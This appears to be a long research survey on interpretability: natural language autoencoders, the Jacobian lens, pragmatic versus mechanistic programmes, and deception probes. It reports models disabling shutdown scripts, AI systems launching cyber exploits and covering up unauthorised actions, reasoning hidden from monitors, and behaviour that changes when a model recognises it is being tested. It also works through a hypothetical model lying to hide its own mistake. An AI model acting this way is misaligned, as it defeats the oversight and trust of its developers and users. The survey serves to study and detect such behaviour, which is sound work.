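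Private codes can develop without anyone designing them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on stories and market scenes built from templates, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. One code used a slot in the template that the target model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained the information the words appeared to give.

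Larger autoencoders can also reconstruct well from false descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the warm start. The resulting autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for a normal one, but 99.3 per cent of its claims about the text were implausible.

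This result is less damaging to the method than it looks, because Claude's false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that last word, explained 67 per cent. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the score. But if so, a reader can infer almost nothing about the rest of the description from a good score.

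The normal autoencoder in that experiment was not very accurate either. After the warm start, 21 per cent of its claims were plausible, and by the end of training only 7.6 per cent were. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better, and 64 per cent of its claims about general themes were plausible, but only 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied descriptions of activations produced by four autoencoders released by Anthropic. They found that more than three quarters of the claims in these descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. But another language model could use the same descriptions to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

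One of their examples suggests how both can be true. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they share sounds and letters with the right name, which may be enough to move the reconstruction closer to the target.

Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude models. Neither team saw the decline in false claims that one would expect if training for reconstruction favored true explanations.

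Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text, which people can compare with the text itself. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case the second half could be false or missing without affecting the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text.

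The warm start is another reason for caution, because its summaries are one model's guesses, based on the text, about what another model would be thinking. A verbaliser that kept making such guesses would resemble the human simulator from the previous section.

### Checks on the descriptions

Paraphrasing tests whether a code depends on exact wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes hidden in word order or odd phrasing. But paraphrasing can't detect a code in which one ordinary meaning stands for another. If "rabbit" stood for a mouse, a French translation would preserve the error.

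A reconstructor that has never seen the verbaliser's output is a better test for that kind of code. In Dingeto's artificial stories and scenes, the original reconstructor depended on 53 to 89 per cent of the claims in the coded slots, while an independent one depended on 8 to 23 per cent. The independent reconstructor still depended on true claims.

Dingeto did not run this test on a large autoencoder, but did check whether the reconstructions from one, Anthropic's autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, depended on the specific claims in its descriptions. Changing one claim at a time made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of claims. This check is not very sensitive, so the true figure is probably higher.

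Researchers can also edit a description and use the result to steer the model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends its next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the given line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added a multiple of the difference, R(edited) − R(original), to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

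This is evidence against a private code for these words, because a code that swapped the two animals would have pushed the model toward the wrong one. It is weaker evidence that the model had a plan, since the added vector might only make the word "mouse" more likely.

Another experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, though the edit did not promote any particular number. They take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may have responded to the vector as it would to a new instruction, so the state could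 represent the instructions rather than a belief about them. The model's original preference for even numbers also varied with small details of the prompt.

Planted facts can help test whether a verbaliser only guesses from context. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added vectors for 58 concepts, one at a time, to Qwen3-8B's activations while it processed unrelated text. If the verbaliser names the added concept, it can't have got it from the text. The autoencoders got better at naming the added concepts for most of their training, and a version that reads many layers at once did better still.

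Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about the writers of texts, such as their native language. For almost every wording of the question, its guesses were more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. So the descriptions contained information that the model had but could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model would not have needed the activations.

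Better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and about when a book was written.

The researchers also tried rewarding claims that a judge model could verify. Using this reward only in a short final phase of training made the descriptions more accurate but less sensitive to the planted concepts. Using it throughout training made them vague, which is predictable because vague claims are rarely false.

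The checks so far mostly test what an activation contains. An explanation of a model's behaviour should also help someone predict what would change that behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviours from real prompts and found some edits to the prompts that removed them and some that did not. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

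The team then asked AI agents to predict the effects of such edits. Agents that could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit mattered. An auditor may still get testable hypotheses from the tools, as in the language-switching case, but here the agents were not allowed to run tests.

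### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens has no verbaliser, so it can't invent a story. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced it as a refinement of the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same words. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at the earlier layer ℓ would alter the final layer:

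J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative measures the effect of the activation at token t on the final layer at the same or a later token t′. Averaging it over many positions in 1,000 prompts captures what a direction tends to make the model write. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's final scoring matrix ranks every token in the vocabulary. The method involves no optimisation. Users infer that the top-ranked tokens name concepts the model is ready to put into words and, more ambitiously, concepts it is reasoning with.

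In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, deeper in the model, "seven". In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers replaced the Soccer direction with the Rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

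Because the lens is built from effects on output, we should expect it to have some success at changing the output. For a harder test, the researchers computed a vector for each concept by a different method and split it into a part that a few lens directions could account for and a remainder. The first part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses when it reports a concept.

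The lens can miss information the model uses. When the model had to continue a story written in the past tense, it chose suitable words even though "past" never appeared in the readout. The word appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. Lens directions typically account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in an activation, and readouts from about the first third of the layers are mostly noise. An auditor therefore can't rule out suspicious computation just because the readout contains no suspicious words.

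In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The original average gives equal weight to every position, including some that contribute mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate J for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious tokens. In the team's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Because its weights are learned, this version does optimise something, so a clean readout partly reflects what its designers counted as a good one.

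Both versions give single tokens, so the user has to supply the rest of the sentence. The word "fake" appeared in readouts from safety tests, and the researchers took it as a sign that the model had recognised it was being tested. Removing such directions sometimes made the model behave worse, so they do affect its behaviour. But "fake" could refer to the scenario, to a document within it or to something the model is about to make up, and the user cannot tell which from the list of words.

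## Is success at prediction and control enough?

An auditor may not need to know exactly what the label "fake" on a direction refers to. If removing the direction makes a model misbehave, the model's good behaviour depended on something the direction carries, and the auditor should trust the original test less. Some researchers now think most interpretability work should aim for results like this. Others object that researchers can't tell when a result will stop holding unless they understand why it holds.

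### The pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why the team changed course in 2025. They recommend starting from a real goal, such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers. They can rarely study such a goal directly, because the models that worry them most don't exist yet. Instead they choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should show whether they are getting closer to the goal. If success at the task wouldn't convince them of that, they should pick a different one.

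The team's own work on sparse autoencoders shows what can go wrong without such a task. During 2024, the team measured its progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. New designs kept improving this score, but the team couldn't say how small the error needed to be or what a smaller error would let anyone do. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but it wasn't realistic.

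The team learned more from predictions about practical use. It expected a probe built from a few autoencoder features to transfer to unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The features did help researchers notice things they weren't looking for, so the team still values them for exploration.

The DeepMind team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, even if those don't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer. The researchers told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished, and left the shutdown script where the model could disable it. Sometimes the model disabled the script, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

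The model's written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation was confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another research group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

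Understanding still has a place in this programme. A proxy task can be to make a prediction from a hypothesis about a model's internals, such as the effect of an untried intervention. It can also be a game in which one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover it. The team wants more researchers to work pragmatically but doesn't want everyone to stop reverse-engineering.

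### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at other levels of abstraction.

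Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what models can now do. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which works less well when the model leaves more of its thinking unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

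An alarm that goes off before an attack only needs to predict the attack. Someone investigating the attack afterwards wants to know what caused it, and a label that helped predict it might give the wrong cause. So even a team that has turned to practical work can't judge all its interpretations by prediction and control alone.

The two teams also differ on how to use proxy tasks. The DeepMind team reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research.

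### The case for understanding

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) compares AI without scientific theories to epidemiology without genetics, and argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques. Potts lists cases from AI. In 2013, researchers used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat the previous best. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which help a transformer continue a pattern it has already seen, led to better designs for a different type of language model. These cases support only the weaker claim that analysis sometimes leads to new techniques.

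Potts admits to having no success story on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, analysis of the model's internals played no part. Potts says that anyone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks should, for now, rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. But Potts expects such tests to fail eventually, as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial, and would therefore invest in interpretability.

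Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a different reason to look for understanding. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour. A network can do well on new data only if it has learned regularities in its training data. Regularities make data compressible, just as an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. The network's internal structure must therefore capture some of these regularities, and a researcher's account of that structure can be right or wrong.

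Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's. The steps match if, at every layer i, the activation sᵢ that the explanation gives is close to the network's activation xᵢ, for inputs from a stated distribution.

This definition makes ontological faithfulness measurable, but it doesn't determine which variables a network uses, because both descriptions of the rotated audio code predict every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny XOR network.

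Even if an explanation exists, people may not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that people can understand it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they accept that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. The recent evidence that many neurons have simple descriptions partly supports this assumption. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) suggests that if neurons are mostly clean, understanding a whole network may be far easier than researchers assumed, but it calls the most optimistic version of this idea highly speculative.

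Critics of the pragmatic programme also worry that proxy tasks crowd out discovery. Newton could not have said in advance how a theory of mechanics would change the world, and would have done badly on any test of short-term usefulness. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But they reply that too many interpretability researchers already do undirected research because they enjoy it. They advise exploring freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the ideas help with any real task. That seems reasonable for an experiment on an existing model, but it would be much harder to apply to a new theory of what networks represent, which might take years to produce a useful prediction.

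### What an empiricist and a structural realist would claim

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about atoms and other things that nobody can see directly. In 1980, Bas van Fraassen argued that science aims for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. On this view, called constructive empiricism, people can accept and use such a theory without believing what it says about the unobservable. As Joshi and colleagues explain, a constructive empiricist would say that a sparse autoencoder's features help to organise observations and to predict and control the model, but would not claim that they are the model's real concepts. An empirically adequate theory must also be right about events that nobody has checked yet, so a "deception" feature that passes every test and then fails in use doesn't meet the standard.

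Structural realists claim more. The mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that when scientists replace a theory, they may give up the entities it described but keep many of its equations. Structural realists conclude that scientists can discover how things are related, even if they can't discover what those things are in themselves. A researcher who held this view would report only what all the equivalent explanations of a network have in common. For the two audio networks, the researcher would report that speech and music move the activation in perpendicular directions and that the decoder responds to both.

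Joshi and colleagues hold that a proof of identifiability shows which relations the evidence settles, and that the variables are only coordinates for describing those relations, just as a place can be located by a grid reference or by its distance and bearing from a landmark. But a structural claim has little content unless it limits which explanations count as equivalent. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that if the maps between network and algorithm are unrestricted, a network that performs a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task.

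### How researchers word their claims

Both views would require more careful wording than many interpretability papers use. In the study mentioned earlier, Joshi and colleagues tried to measure the gap between wording and method by placing each of 186 claims on Pearl's ladder twice, once for its method and once for its wording. For example, training a probe is on the first rung, and patching activations is on the second. "Is decodable from" is first-rung wording, "mediates" is second-rung, and "encodes" and "the circuit" are third-rung. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

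Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5 per cent had a gap (95 per cent confidence interval about 44 to 63 per cent). Most of these gaps were one rung, typically because a paper described a patching experiment as showing what a component "performs" or "encodes", but 12.4 per cent of all claims had a gap of two rungs. The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3 per cent) as elsewhere (52.9 per cent), so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the gaps. The average rate was 64 per cent in papers that searched for circuits and 35 per cent in papers on practical applications.

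Language models did most of the classifying. Claude Opus 4.5 made the first set of judgements under human oversight, and seven models then repeated them independently. Their agreement about the size of the gaps was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Models trained on the same literature may also make the same mistakes.

The rate also depends on the coding rules. Joshi and colleagues counted "may encode" as "encodes", and many authors write "the circuit" when they mean only the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that came only from such conventions, the rate fell to 47 per cent. The study therefore measures only how often a reader could take a claim too strongly.

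It's also easy to misstate a result in the other direction. In an appendix to the same paper, Joshi and colleagues write that removing part-of-speech information had "minimal effect" on BERT's language modelling. They cite the experiment by Elazar and colleagues described earlier, in which BERT lost most of its accuracy.

### The argument about proxies

Pragmatists could accept all this advice about wording without changing their experiments, but Joshi and colleagues also challenge the pragmatic programme itself. A proxy task is useful only if success at it is evidence of something else, such as how a method will perform on other data or other models. But several different facts about a network's internals could explain the same success, and some of them might also lead to failure at the real goal. Success at the proxy can't rule those out, so researchers who want to rely on the method elsewhere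 need evidence that does. Pragmatists therefore still have to answer a question of identifiability about the network's internals.

The two sides also interpret the failures of sparse autoencoder probes differently. The DeepMind team took the probes' poor transfer to new data as a reason to invest less in sparse autoencoders. Joshi and colleagues think the training data didn't determine which features should carry over, and that researchers should improve how they constrain and evaluate autoencoders before giving up on them. Their explanation is plausible, but it came after the failures, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet shown their framework can predict such failures.

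### Two deception detectors

Suppose a company tests two probes for deception on 1,000 conversations. In half of them, the prompt tells the model to lie and it does. In the other half, the prompt doesn't ask for a lie and the model is honest. Probe A responds when the model is trying to make the user believe something false. Probe B responds when the prompt asks for a lie. Both probes get all 1,000 conversations right.

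Then the model lies to a customer to hide its own mistake, although nobody told it to. Probe A flags the lie, but probe B doesn't. Testing the probes on another 10,000 conversations of the original kind would not have revealed this difference. Something similar may explain why the lie detectors described earlier did much worse when a model's lying came from its training rather than from a prompt.

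The test was still worth running. Suppose the company could have ended up with any of 100 probes, where 30 work like A, 20 work like B, and 50 track something irrelevant and fail the test. Before the test, a randomly chosen probe has a 30 per cent chance of catching unprompted lies. If it passes, the chance rises to 60 per cent, because 30 of the 50 probes that pass work like A. So Joshi and colleagues' argument would be too strong if it meant that a proxy is uninformative until researchers have ruled out every rival. But repeating the same kind of test will never raise the chance above 60 per cent, because probes like B will keep passing.

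A second test could use other conversations, in which the model tells the truth despite being prompted to lie, or lies without being prompted to. Probes like A would pass this test and probes like B would fail it.

### True concepts or well-chosen tests?

The second set of conversations was an ordinary test, and it was enough to reject probe B. Nobody had to show that probe A had found the model's own concept of deception. If probe A also responded to sarcasm, "deception" would be the wrong label for it, but that wouldn't matter to a company whose chatbot is never sarcastic. So, according to this argument, researchers only need to rule out the explanations that would fail at the goal.

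A pragmatist can reply that this is already part of the programme. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector which catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. It tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy could differ from the goal, and to test on different kinds of data. The pragmatist can add that proofs of identifiability depend on assumptions that can also fail in use, such as assumptions about which concepts vary independently in the training data. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and say the advantage of a proof is that people know which assumption to check.

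The pragmatist's reply works as long as researchers can think of the rival explanation and run the test that would reject it. Looking inside the model can help them think of it. If researchers found that the value that probe B reads comes almost entirely from the words of the system prompt, they would have a good reason to test the probe on conversations in which nobody asks for a lie.

Sometimes researchers can't run the test at all. For example, a probe C could work like A but give no signal when the model represents its situation as real use. A test can't expose this flaw if the model represents it as a test. Researchers could try to change that representation by intervening on the model's internals, as the auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This works only if the intervention affects whatever the model uses to distinguish tests from real use, so the weak sense of a true concept does matter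 here, although the label "evaluation awareness" doesn't have to be exactly right.

Some failures are also too rare to find by testing. If a model does something catastrophic in one in every 100 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. In a service that handles a billion conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to deal with such cases. Researchers would detect structure as it forms during training and use it to improve a mathematical estimate of how the model behaves. They would then use the estimate to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, without needing to observe one, and train the model to reduce that probability. Parts of this plan depend on unsolved technical problems. To work, the plan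 would need accurate facts about the network's internal structure, but perhaps no English names for any of it.

### Different standards for different tasks

How much researchers need to rule out also depends on their goal. Joshi and colleagues propose different minimum requirements for classification, steering and knowledge editing.

Suppose a network summarises a restaurant review with three numbers, f for the food, s for the service and p for the price. A researcher doesn't know this, and recovers three mixtures of them instead:

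u = f + s  v = f − s  w = p + f

The mixtures are enough for classification. A linear probe trained on labelled reviews can recover f as (u + v)/2, and the other two numbers similarly. Joshi and colleagues therefore say that classification only requires recovering the variables up to an affine transformation, which is a reversible linear mixture plus constants.

Steering requires more. If the researcher raises u by 2 to make a review more favourable, keeping v and w fixed, f and s each rise by 1, as intended, but p falls by 1. To avoid this side effect, the researcher has to separate food and service from price, but not from each other, because both should rise. Joshi and colleagues call this blockwise identification.

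Editing a single fact is the most demanding task. Suppose the food scores 3 and the service scores 1, so u is 4 and v is 2. The researcher wants to raise the food score to 5 without changing anything else. Raising u to 6 makes the food score 4 and the service score 2, so both are wrong. The researcher needs each variable separately, although their order and scale don't matter. Labels for service and price would solve the problem here, but an edit to a language model should leave thousands of other facts unchanged, and nobody can label them all.

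These minimums are proposals, and Joshi and colleagues leave open which are the weakest that would suffice. ROME's ability to insert a false answer at almost any layer, described earlier, doesn't necessarily contradict them, because inserting an answer is only part of editing a fact. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that an edited model can return to its old answer when someone rephrases the question, and that several edits don't combine reliably.

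The standard for classification may be too low for some uses. Probes A and B could both be linear functions of the same activations, so a company couldn't choose between them by recovering those activations up to an affine transformation. It would have to use the labelled conversations. If it wants to detect a kind of lie that doesn't appear in those conversations, it needs stronger evidence about what its probe responds to than someone sorting reviews like those used in training.
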